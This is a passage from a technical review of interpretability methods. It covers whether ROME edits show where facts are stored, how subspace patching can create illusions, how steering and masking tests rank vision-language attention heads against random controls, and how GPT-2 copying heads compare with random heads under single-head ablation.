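Many studies check a localisation by editing the part it points to and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues list three things that such a check does not show by itself:

- that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localisation;
- that editing this part is necessary for the change;
- that this part is the best one to edit.

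In their own data, the first of these fails because the correlation is near zero. The second also fails, because edits at almost any other layer work too. ("Necessary" here refers to where one has to edit, not to whether the unedited model needs the part.) As for the third, layer 6 is a good choice on average, but it is equally good for facts that trace elsewhere.

These results don't prove the tracing maps wrong. Hase and colleagues defend the maps by arguing that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes the prompt, whereas editing tests where one can best intervene to change the answer. Information builds up gradually across layers, so a strong enough signal from one layer might override what five or ten others contribute. They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, though they find this puzzling because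 swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it.

The defence is reasonable, but if the two questions are independent, ROME's success no longer supports the tracing map. The claim that middle MLP layers store facts would then have to rest on tracing and other evidence.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism by which an edit could work in a layer that does not hold the fact. It starts from a finer kind of activation patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one *direction*, a list of numbers v of length one. If h is the present activation and h′ the one from another prompt, the patched activation is

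h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were not always zero, like the idle unit D in this report's first toy network.

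Now take x = 1 and patch from a run with x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have the same effect, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch carries this difference over to the second unit, which passes it to the output. Patching either of these two units alone would have done nothing.

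This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, the down-projection matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues test for the problem by removing the part of a direction that has no effect on this output and patching along the rest.

They tried this on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere together and John then gives something to an unnamed person. GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. A direction they had trained in the MLP block of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, on names and sentences it had not seen in training. Without its disconnected part, it reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and patching the whole block slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test easily, with reductions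 of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

They also replaced the block's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even larger effect. This control is especially telling because random weights contain no learned information about names.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect.

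Like the rank-one edits to truthfulness heads, ROME's edit adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. A patch along a direction v does the same, adding Wv scaled by v·h′ − v·h. Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention along one direction closely reproduces ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, if the direction can have any length. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also showed that each patch along a direction has a matching rank-one edit.

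A rank-one edit can therefore succeed by opening a route that the unedited model does not use, which would explain why ROME works at so many layers. Makelov and colleagues accept this as a way of editing, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to infer from the edit's success that the layer stores the fact. ROME's usual layer in GPT-2 XL, layer 17, lies just outside the range where the match is closest, so the explanation is best supported at layers that people seldom edit.

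### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such patches an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful description of what the network represents may well include a disconnected part.

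Their main argument is that the third unit of the toy network also fails the test, even though everyone accepts it as the real carrier. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on a choice of scale. The definition of a patch requires a direction of length one, and the part that remains is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of exactly 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but here it weakens it. The disputed direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart. The toy network is too small for this because it has only one output number, so the argument has to be settled on real models.

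Wu and colleagues object that patching along the disputed direction in the name task changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the model's preference by almost half is a lot for one component among several. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the fact experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of those directions as evidence about how the model represents facts, but it matters less for the link to ROME, which also edits one fact at a time.

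Much of the dispute concerns what to call the effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since a change of coordinates makes the disputed direction look like the real one. In a real model, they assume that MLP blocks and attention heads are meaningful units. The reply still gives no reason to infer that a fact is stored where a ROME edit succeeds.

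### What edits do inside the model

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens inside a model after an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits and trained a single mask that either keeps or zeroes each weight of the edited matrix. The training objective favoured masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, zeroed few weights, and stayed close to the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

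| Model | Weights zeroed | Unseen ROME edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

The mask cannot have memorised answers to facts it was not trained on, so most of the original knowledge must still be in the edited model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME suppresses facts rather than overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushes towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the same layer pushed towards the original answer before the edit. Attention in later layers amplifies this signal, and the mask removes the amplification. The edited layer contributed little before the edit and dominates after it, as one would expect if edits activate a dormant pathway, but the study did not test that explanation.

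The results do not show where the original fact was stored. It may have survived in other layers, or in the 90% of the edited matrix that the mask keeps.

Holmov and colleagues did not compare their mask with a random mask of the same size. This omission probably does not matter for reversing edits. They also tried four simpler rules for choosing weights, such as picking those the edit had changed most. With these rules, they had to zero between 30% and nearly all of the matrix to reverse 90% of the edits, and zeroing a random 10% would be unlikely to work better.

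The gap matters more for their other main result. When they kept the mask active while ROME computed its edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that the masked weights are necessary for editing. But zeroing about a million weights in the layer might hinder an edit whichever weights were chosen, and more than a third of the edits succeeded anyway. A stricter control, like the one suggested for the refusal rows, would be to train a second mask on the remaining weights and test whether it reverses edits equally well.

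Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared successful and failed edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, with about 50 of each for each of four editing methods. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs raised or lowered the probability of the old and new answers. In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers was mainly responsible for raising the new answer's probability, even when the edit itself was to an earlier MLP block. The failed edits are a control for the outcome but not for the edit's location, and the measurements were made without intervening in the model.

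To test the pattern, Cao and colleagues steered different ranges of layers towards the new answer. They compared ranges of equal size but used no random sets of layers or components. The table gives an average of five scores, where 1 is best, on 120 edits in GPT-2 XL.

| Layers steered | Attention output only | Attention output combined with the residual stream | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
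| 0–25 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 15–40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 22–47 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 31–47 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

Steering layers 15–40, the range the attribution suggested, works clearly better than steering the earliest layers. When the steering changes only attention, layers 15–40 also work better than the last 17 layers, though the last 17 are a shorter range. When the steering includes the residual stream, the last 17 layers work just as well, so the advantage of the suggested range depends on the kind of edit.

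The MLP column shows the opposite risk, which is ruling out a location because one kind of edit fails there. Steering the MLP outputs of layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer for only 3% of the facts, but ROME, which changes a single MLP matrix within that range, produced the new answer for all of them.

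## Image-reading heads: random heads steer as well, but only some chosen heads are needed

Steering the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL failed in layers where ROME succeeded, so a location can pass one test and fail another. *Vision-language models*, which answer questions about images, are a clearer example. They convert image patches into *image tokens*, lists of numbers that they process alongside text tokens. Their attention heads carry information from the image tokens to the text. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of 36 layers.

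In 2026, two research groups reported that a small share of heads does most of the image reading. One group tested its heads by steering them and the other by removing them. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran both tests on both kinds of head, with many layer-matched random sets as controls.

### Two published sets of heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips and picked the 100 heads that paid the most attention to the panel in question. They then forced these heads to attend to a target panel while the model answered a general question about the strip. Another language model judged that the answer described the target panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials. With 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, the figure was 14.6%, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Random sets of other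 sizes reached at most 15.3%. On ordinary photographs, steering towards an object worked in 76.5% of cases with the chosen heads and 25.9% with random ones.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models for the coordinates of a box around a described object. They chose the 20 heads with the most attention from the answer's tokens to the object's part of the image, and zeroed these heads' outputs. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 20.4%, while zeroing 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. Across all eleven models they tested, zeroing the chosen heads left accuracy between 5% and 32%, while zeroing random heads lowered it by at most 8 points. They broke down errors by type for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the chosen heads zeroed, it still wrote valid coordinates in most cases, but for the wrong place.

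### Twelve ways to choose the heads

At each position in the text, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens up to that position. Let A_ij be the weight that position i gives to token j. Let T be the image tokens of the region a question is about, and Q the positions whose attention the researcher reads. A head's score is the average over many examples of

(1/|Q|) Σ_{i in Q} Σ_{j in T} A_ij

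If Q contains two positions, which put weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on the region, the head scores 0.2. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices that the formula leaves open:

- The query is either *ordinal*, asking about the third panel from the left, for instance, or *referring*, such as "Find the truck."
- The positions in Q are the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the query, or the tokens of the model's answer.
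- The images are strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

Together these give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 selection rules, each picking 100 heads. Gandikota and Bau's rule uses ordinal queries, the last token and comics. Park and colleagues' rule is closest to those that use referring queries and answer tokens.

Which 100 heads are chosen depends a great deal on the images, query type and positions used to choose them. Two random halves of the same data give 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the images leaves a median of 84 in common, changing the query type leaves 55, and changing the positions leaves 49.

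### The steering test

The test image is a two-by-two grid of photographs, and each of four answer options belongs to one cell. A head computes its weights by exponentiating a raw score for each token and dividing by the total. To steer a set of heads S towards a cell, Kadir and Sonntag added β to the raw scores of that cell's tokens and subtracted β from those of all other image tokens. They set β to 10,000, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. They steered S once towards the cell of the correct option c and once towards the cell of a wrong option d, and compared the probability of answering c:

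steering score = P(c | S steered to c's cell) − P(c | S steered to d's cell)

If the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, the score is 0.40. If the intervention also does damage that lowers both by 0.10, they become 0.60 and 0.20, and the score is still 0.40. A general preference for option c cancels in the same way. Damage that reduced the model to guessing would make both probabilities 0.25, so it could hide a steering effect but not create one.

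### The masking test

Kadir and Sonntag masked the image from a set of heads by subtracting β from those heads' raw scores for all image tokens. The other heads could still attend to the image. The model then had to choose which of four options a photograph showed. The photograph showed one of the options in the matched version and none of them in the mismatched version.

masking score = fall in P(c) on matched images − fall in P(c) on mismatched images

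The subtraction should remove side effects unrelated to seeing the answer, such as a shift towards one letter. As Kadir and Sonntag point out, it cannot remove general damage here. Without masking, P(c) was 0.995 on matched images and 0.217 on mismatched ones. Damage that reduced the model to guessing would move both to 0.25, giving a score of

(0.995 − 0.25) − (0.217 − 0.25) = 0.778

This would look like almost complete dependence on the masked heads. Kadir and Sonntag therefore added a second contrast, which uses the grid and hides a single cell from the heads:

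grid masking score = P(c | d's cell hidden from S) − P(c | c's cell hidden from S)

Both terms hide the same number of tokens, so general damage should lower both equally.

### The results split

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each p-value is a rank among layer-matched random sets. The masking scores of the two rules with referring queries and query tokens used 250 random sets, and everything else used 20. The random sets' average masking scores are all within 0.004 of zero.

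| Images | Query | Positions read | Steering, chosen | Steering, random average | p | Masking, chosen | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | ordinal | last token | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.43 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| Comics | ordinal | answer | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Comics | ordinal | query | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Comics | referring | last token | −0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
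| Comics | referring | answer | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Comics | referring | query | 0.17 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Photographs | ordinal | last token | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Photographs | ordinal | answer | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Photographs | ordinal | query | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Photographs | referring | last token | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
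| Photographs | referring | answer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Photographs | referring | query | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

No chosen set steers significantly better than its random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, even though the 20 sets for each rule all have the same number of heads in any given layer. A set's attention to the image does not predict its score either.

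This is only weak evidence that the chosen heads have no advantage for steering, because the random scores are so scattered that the test would usually miss a moderate advantage. The strength of the steering also matters. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so adding 10,000 to some raw scores leaves almost no attention for the text, including the question. Kadir and Sonntag also ran a small trial with β = 3, which multiplies the cell's weight relative to the text by only about 20. The two sets found with referring queries and query tokens then scored 0.87 (comics) and 0.79 (photographs), while the best of five random sets scored 0.03 and 0.35. Five random sets are few, but the gaps are wide, so random heads may steer as well as the chosen ones only when the steering is very strong.

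Masking separates the rules much better. All four query-token sets beat all 20 of their random sets, and so did three of the four answer-token sets. None of the last-token sets did, including the one chosen by Gandikota and Bau's rule. The two sets with referring queries and query tokens also beat all 250 of their random sets, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations of the random scores. Their p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.048 when multiplied by 12 to correct for the twelve tests, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The other ten rules had only 20 random sets each, so none could have passed this correction, however strong its effect.

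Masking the image from the photograph-based set had a modest effect on this task, lowering P(c) from 0.995 to 0.883. The model usually still answered correctly, so the heads are not strictly necessary. They matter more on the grid, where the model has to use a particular part of the image. There, the query-token and answer-token sets scored 0.18 to 0.38 out of a possible 0.716, while the last-token sets scored at most 0.007.

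Kadir and Sonntag also masked the image at only some positions in the text. For the photograph-based set, masking it at the question and the answer options gave a score of 0.140, and masking it at the last position gave 0.000. The model apparently copies the relevant image information into the question tokens and reads it from there when it answers.

### Sets built to do damage

Masking any sufficiently disruptive set of heads might produce a score this high. To test this, Kadir and Sonntag masked five other sets: the 100 heads with the most attention on the first token, the 100 with the most attention on text, all 96 heads of three neighbouring layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. These sets scored between −0.001 and 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the photograph-based set in the same run.

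A stress test like this needs sets of heads that can harm the model's answers when disrupted. To check this, Kadir and Sonntag masked the text from each set instead, on questions that the model could answer without the image. P(c) fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for four of the five sets, but by only 0.01 for the first-token heads, so they are a poor test.

The same check shows that the chosen heads have some general importance beyond reading images. Masking the text from them lowered P(c) on the text-only questions by 0.645, while masking it from the 100 heads with the most attention on text lowered it by 0.415. Masking only the image from the chosen heads left the text-only questions unaffected, so the masking score does reflect their use of the image.

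The chosen heads also attend to the image three to six times as much as the layer-matched random sets. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew further controls, matched on both layer and image attention, and every masking effect survived. The 100 heads with the most image attention in the model scored −0.002, so high image attention does not make a head necessary. The steering results did change, with four of the sets found with ordinal queries now beating all 20 of their random sets, where chance would produce about 0.6 such results in twelve tests. The choice of matching criterion can therefore change the conclusion.

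The masking effect of referring queries and query tokens also appeared in Qwen3-VL-4B (score 0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (score 0.029).

### What a single random draw can do

Kadir and Sonntag criticise both earlier studies for comparing the chosen heads with a single random set. In Kadir and Sonntag's own steering test, a chosen set that scored 0.15 would look far better than a random set at −0.34 and far worse than one at 0.84. More test questions would not solve this problem. On 11 pointing tasks, Kadir and Sonntag also compared 20 heads chosen by Gandikota and Bau's rule with one random set. The chosen heads scored 0.139 for steering and the random set scored 0.102, a difference with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 880 questions. Like the confidence intervals for the refusal rates, this p-value does not account for variation between random sets.

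The spread from −0.34 to +0.84 does not carry over directly to Gandikota and Bau's experiment, which used different images and written answers, but their own results give some reason for caution. When they drew the random heads from those with below-median attention scores, the control rose from 14.6% to 38.6%. In another model, InternVL3.5-8B, random heads scored higher than the chosen ones at set sizes of 10, 25 and 50, although at their best size, 140, the chosen heads scored 62.7% against 31.0%. Even a control of 38.6% is far below the chosen heads' 83.1%, so those heads probably steer descriptions of comic strips better than most others, though the size of their advantage is less certain.

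The masking result does not show that Gandikota and Bau's heads are unused. In the masking test, the model answers with a single letter, whereas Gandikota and Bau found their heads by studying how a model describes a sequence of panels. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies 32 heads that retrieve the next part of an image during such a task. Of these, 23 are among Gandikota and Bau's top 100, while about three would be expected by chance.

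A single draw is less risky for masking because random masking scores vary so little, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 across the 250 random sets. Park and colleagues' random sets were similarly harmless in all eleven models, so luck in the draw is unlikely to explain their result. But they did not match the random heads by layer, and zeroing a head's output removes whatever it carries from the text as well as from the image. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from damage unrelated to vision, although the valid coordinates make a general breakdown less likely.

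### Why a part can be sufficient but not necessary

Some random sets of heads steered Qwen3-VL-8B strongly, but masking the image from random sets hardly affected it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows how steering and masking can give different results. The theory treats a decision as the sum of a constant and contributions from several *carriers*, such as attention heads. The model gives one answer if the sum is positive and another if it is negative.

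Take three carriers and a constant of 0.5. On prompt X each carrier contributes 1, and on prompt Y each contributes −0.5:

score on X = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5

score on Y = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1

Patching any one carrier's value from X into the run on Y gives 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Removing any one carrier on Y gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all three gives 0.5, which flips it.

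Patching a carrier changes the score by the difference between its values on the two prompts (1.5 here), while removing it changes the score by the size of its value on the current prompt (0.5 here). Either change can be large when the other is small, so a carrier can pass one test and fail the other even without measurement error. This kind of redundancy may also explain why different sets of rows could install refusal.

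Steering attention, like patching, puts new content into a head's output, and that content can change the answer even if the head contributed little before. Masking removes only what the head was already contributing from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have a lot of redundancy here, since masking the image from 400 random heads, more than a third of the total, lowered P(c) by only 0.010.

Khemais looked for the same pattern in small transformers trained to look up values in a list. In one, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped 85% of the answers, while ablating the weights that produce that output left 57% of the answers correct. This only partly supports the theory, because the ablation spoiled the other 43%, which shows that the block matters.

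### When later layers compensate

In the three-carrier example, the remaining carriers keep the values they had before the removal. In *self-repair*, by contrast, later parts of the network change their output in response to the removal. Khemais cites the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When they ablated an attention layer in a language model, later layers compensated. The backup heads described earlier are another example.

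Suppose one head contributes −1.5 and the constant is again 0.5, so the score is −1. Removing the head should raise the score to 0.5 and flip the answer. But if a later head that normally contributes 0 now contributes −1, the score is −0.5 and the answer stays the same. An experimenter who looks only at the answer cannot distinguish this compensation from redundancy. Holding all other parts at their original values during the removal would distinguish them, because the answer would then flip in this example but not in the three-carrier one.

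Parts can also interact without any backup, because removing a head changes the input to the MLP block in its own layer. In one of Khemais's networks, removing a single head produced a systematic error on 93% of the first type of prompt and left the second type almost intact. Removing the same head together with its layer's MLP block produced the opposite error on 97.7% of the second type and restored performance on the first. Testing only the larger removal would have suggested that these parts mattered for just one type of prompt.

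Kadir and Sonntag did not measure how later layers respond to masking. The last-token heads could therefore score near zero because they are redundant, because later layers compensate for the masking, or because they play no part in the task.

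## Copying heads in GPT-2: stronger than random heads, but not shown to be specific to copying

The heads that Qwen3-VL-8B needed for reading images also mattered for questions without images. Huang encountered a similar problem in a much smaller experiment to find the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy a word from earlier in the text. The experiment takes about 200 seconds on a computer without a graphics card, so a reader could repeat it.

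### The copying task and the choice of heads

Each prompt lists four common words, adds a full stop and repeats the first three words, as in "river chair music stone . river chair music". The correct next word is "stone". Huang generated 200 such prompts, using only words that form a single token, and split them in half before measuring any head. Huang used the *discovery* half to choose the heads and the *held-out* half to test them. Huang also included a second task of 200 sums, such as "Q: 7+12=", to check whether the chosen heads matter only for copying. The sums were not used to choose the heads.

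GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Huang zeroed each head in turn and measured

effect = average log p(correct answer), intact model − average log p(correct answer), head zeroed

The logarithm is natural, so effects are measured in *nats*. An effect of 0.1 nats means the probability of the correct answer typically falls to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its former value. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery half were heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11.

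Testing these heads on the prompts used to select them would have favoured them. Even if no head had any effect and the measurements were pure noise, the five highest of the 144 would average about two standard errors above zero, while random sets of five would average about zero. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis. Testing on held-out prompts probably changed little here, since the rankings of the 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. But both halves use the same template and pool of words, so the held-out test does not test other kinds of copying.

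### Zeroing a slice in the wrong place

The code that Huang started from zeroed a slice of the layer's output, after the output matrix had mixed the heads. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 768 numbers, 64 from each head, into the 768 that the layer adds to the residual stream. The code zeroed 64 of those 768 outputs.

A layer with two heads, each putting out one number, shows the difference. Let the heads put out 2 and 1, and let the output matrix have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The layer then adds

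(1·2 + 2·1, 3·2 + 1·1) = (4, 7)

to the residual stream. Removing the first head means setting its 2 to zero before the multiplication, which gives (2, 1). Zeroing the first number afterwards gives (0, 7). That removes 2 units contributed by the first head and 2 contributed by the second, and it leaves the first head's other contribution, 6, in place.

The wrong version has the same effect as zeroing 64 rows of the output matrix, whereas removing a head means zeroing 64 columns. It would be a valid edit in a study of row zeroing, but the results would not be evidence about heads.

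Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The correlation between their effects was 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The correlation is more informative than the lack of overlap, because two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share none of their top five about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001.

The two versions differed by 0.067 nats per head on average. Huang describes this difference as comparable to the effect of the chosen heads, but their effect is six times larger. The difference is still more than twice the average effect of a head, so for most heads the error would be larger than the effect being measured.

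A random control would not have exposed the mistake, because zeroing 64 rows has real effects even if the rows are wrongly labelled "head 7". Those effects would recur on held-out prompts and could well be larger for some groups of rows than for others. Huang therefore added automatic tests that run before the experiment and check which numbers the code changes.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 Small gets 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums, so accuracy is not much use as a measure of damage on either task. On the sums, accuracy cannot fall any further (a *floor effect*). On the copying prompts, accuracy has plenty of room to fall, but it drops only when the model ranks another word above the correct one, so near this ceiling it can miss substantial damage.

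The average log-probability of the correct word is −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.10, the correct word could drop to 0.11, a fall of 1.4 nats, without any change in accuracy. That fall is more than three times the average effect of the chosen heads. On the sums, the average log-probability is −7.44 nats, a typical probability of 0.0006, and it can still go up or down.

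*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows how a floor in accuracy can hide a large effect. OLMo 1B got only 1% of a set of copying prompts right, and zeroing five heads in layer 0 lowered this by less than one percentage point, to 0.25%. But the loss on the same prompts rose from 9.47 to 11.33 nats, so the correct token typically kept less than a sixth of its original probability.

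Heimersheim and Nanda point out two weaknesses of log-probability. It hardly changes once a model is nearly certain, though this is not a concern at a typical probability of 0.44. It also cannot distinguish a part that favours the correct answer from one that favours a whole class of answers. If zeroing a head made GPT-2 less likely to continue with any word from the list, the log-probability of "stone" would fall even if the model still favoured "stone" over "river" as strongly as before. Subtracting the score for "river" from the score for "stone" would remove this ambiguity.

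### Larger effects than random heads

Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. The table gives the averages in nats for both models. The arithmetic effects are differences between the published figures.

| | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying effect, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying effect, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
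| Copying effect, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic effect, chosen heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for copying minus arithmetic | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Zeroing one of the chosen heads in GPT-2 Small typically cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads, so the rank p-value is 0.001 for each comparison. The same was true in DistilGPT2.

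These p-values show mainly that the ranking of heads is reproducible. Huang never removed the five heads together. A set's score is the average of five effects measured one head at a time, so scoring another random set takes only a little arithmetic. By construction, the chosen five have the highest score of all 481 million possible sets on the discovery half. The ranking on the held-out half is nearly the same, so a random set was very unlikely to score higher there. The top five heads in any stable ranking would also beat random sets. The size of the effect is more informative, because the chosen heads have eight times the effect of other heads in their layers.

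Layer matching made a larger difference here than the table shows. The random sets could include the chosen heads, which account for about half of the random average of 0.029 nats. The average for the other 139 heads is about 0.015 nats, less than a third of the layer-matched figure. In DistilGPT2, excluding the chosen heads lowers the random average from 0.080 to about 0.042 nats, so there too, heads from the matched layers have larger effects than heads drawn from all layers.

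### Sums suffer too

The chosen heads in GPT-2 Small affect the sums about two thirds as much as they affect copying (0.273 against 0.412 nats). To test behaviour specificity, Huang subtracted the effect on the sums from the effect on copying, and did the same for 1,000 random sets of heads. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads, and it was at least as large for 77 of the random sets (p = 0.078).

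Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to do so once and report the result whatever it was. The chosen heads again had a stronger effect on copying than both kinds of control (p = 0.001). But the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of the random sets now produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.274).

The GPT-2 Small results suggest that the five heads affect copying more than random heads from the same layers do, but they don't show that this effect is specific to copying. The heads may stand out only because they are important in general, like unit G in the toy network. Huang therefore claims a reproducible effect on copying but does not claim that the heads carry out the copying.

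Testing the difference directly was the right choice. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that an effect can be significant on one task and not on the other even when the two effects are practically the same size, so the common shortcut of comparing significance doesn't establish a difference. Likewise, DistilGPT2 passed the specificity test and GPT-2 Small did not, but Huang did not test whether the models differ. A p-value of 0.274 also doesn't show that GPT-2's heads lack specificity.

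The sums are a poor comparison in any case, because GPT-2 Small cannot add. Zeroing a head cannot damage an ability the model doesn't have, so the arithmetic effect must reflect something else, such as the probability the model assigns to a number appearing after an equals sign.

The arithmetic answers also have less room to fall because their log-probabilities start so low. A model guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give each a log-probability of −10.8. Copying would then lose 10.0 nats and arithmetic 3.4, so an edit that destroyed the whole model would score 6.6 nats for "specificity" to copying. Comparing with random heads does not fully correct for this, because random heads do much less damage. The effect probably does not explain DistilGPT2's result, since its chosen heads affected copying six times as much as arithmetic and total collapse would give a ratio of only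 about three. In GPT-2 Small, however, the ratio is 1.5. This comparison is rough, because mild damage may not follow the same ratio as collapse.

The specificity test also lacks a layer-matched control. Huang could add one with almost no extra work, since the effects on both tasks are already available for every head. Using a second task that the model can do would improve the test more.

### The heads known for copying are elsewhere

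Researchers already knew of heads in GPT-2 Small that seem suited to this task, called *induction heads*. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time and makes that word more likely to come next. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found the five heads that show this attention pattern most strongly. All of them are in layers 5 to 7, and none is among the five that Huang chose.

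Wang tested the five heads on a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model had a loss of 12.61 nats on the first half and 0.21 on the second, where it could copy. Replacing the output of all five heads with its average raised the loss on the second half to 7.65 nats and removed 60.8% of the gain from copying. Doing the same to five random sets of heads from matching layers removed at most 1.4%. Replacing the five heads' output raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, so these heads look much more specific to copying, as far as we can tell from an average over ordinary text.

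The longer sequences may explain part of the disagreement, but the two experiments also removed heads differently. Huang removed one head at a time, which can miss redundant heads. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, Wang found that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the gain by only 4.7%, while removing a group of 47 heads that included those five reduced it by 93.4%.

Huang also used only zeroing, which, as Wang explains, can exaggerate a head's importance if later layers rely on its average output. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zeroing one head in Gemma-2-2B weakened an internal signal for repeated words by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average strengthened the signal by 7%. The gap was smaller in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing five mathematics heads from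 Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% with zeroing and by 36.3% with mean replacement.

Four of the five heads Huang chose are in the first two layers, so nearly every later component could depend on their average output. Repeating the selection with mean replacement would take a few minutes and would show whether these heads pass on information about the words in the list or just a constant signal that the rest of the model needs.

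## Circuits for six tasks: removing another task's circuit does similar damage

Huang compared copying with only one other task, which GPT-2 Small could not do. Li and Subramani tested specificity with six tasks, on five models that can do most of them well. They studied *circuits*, which are small sets of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its necessity or its sufficiency. Li and Subramani also tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them harms that task more than others.

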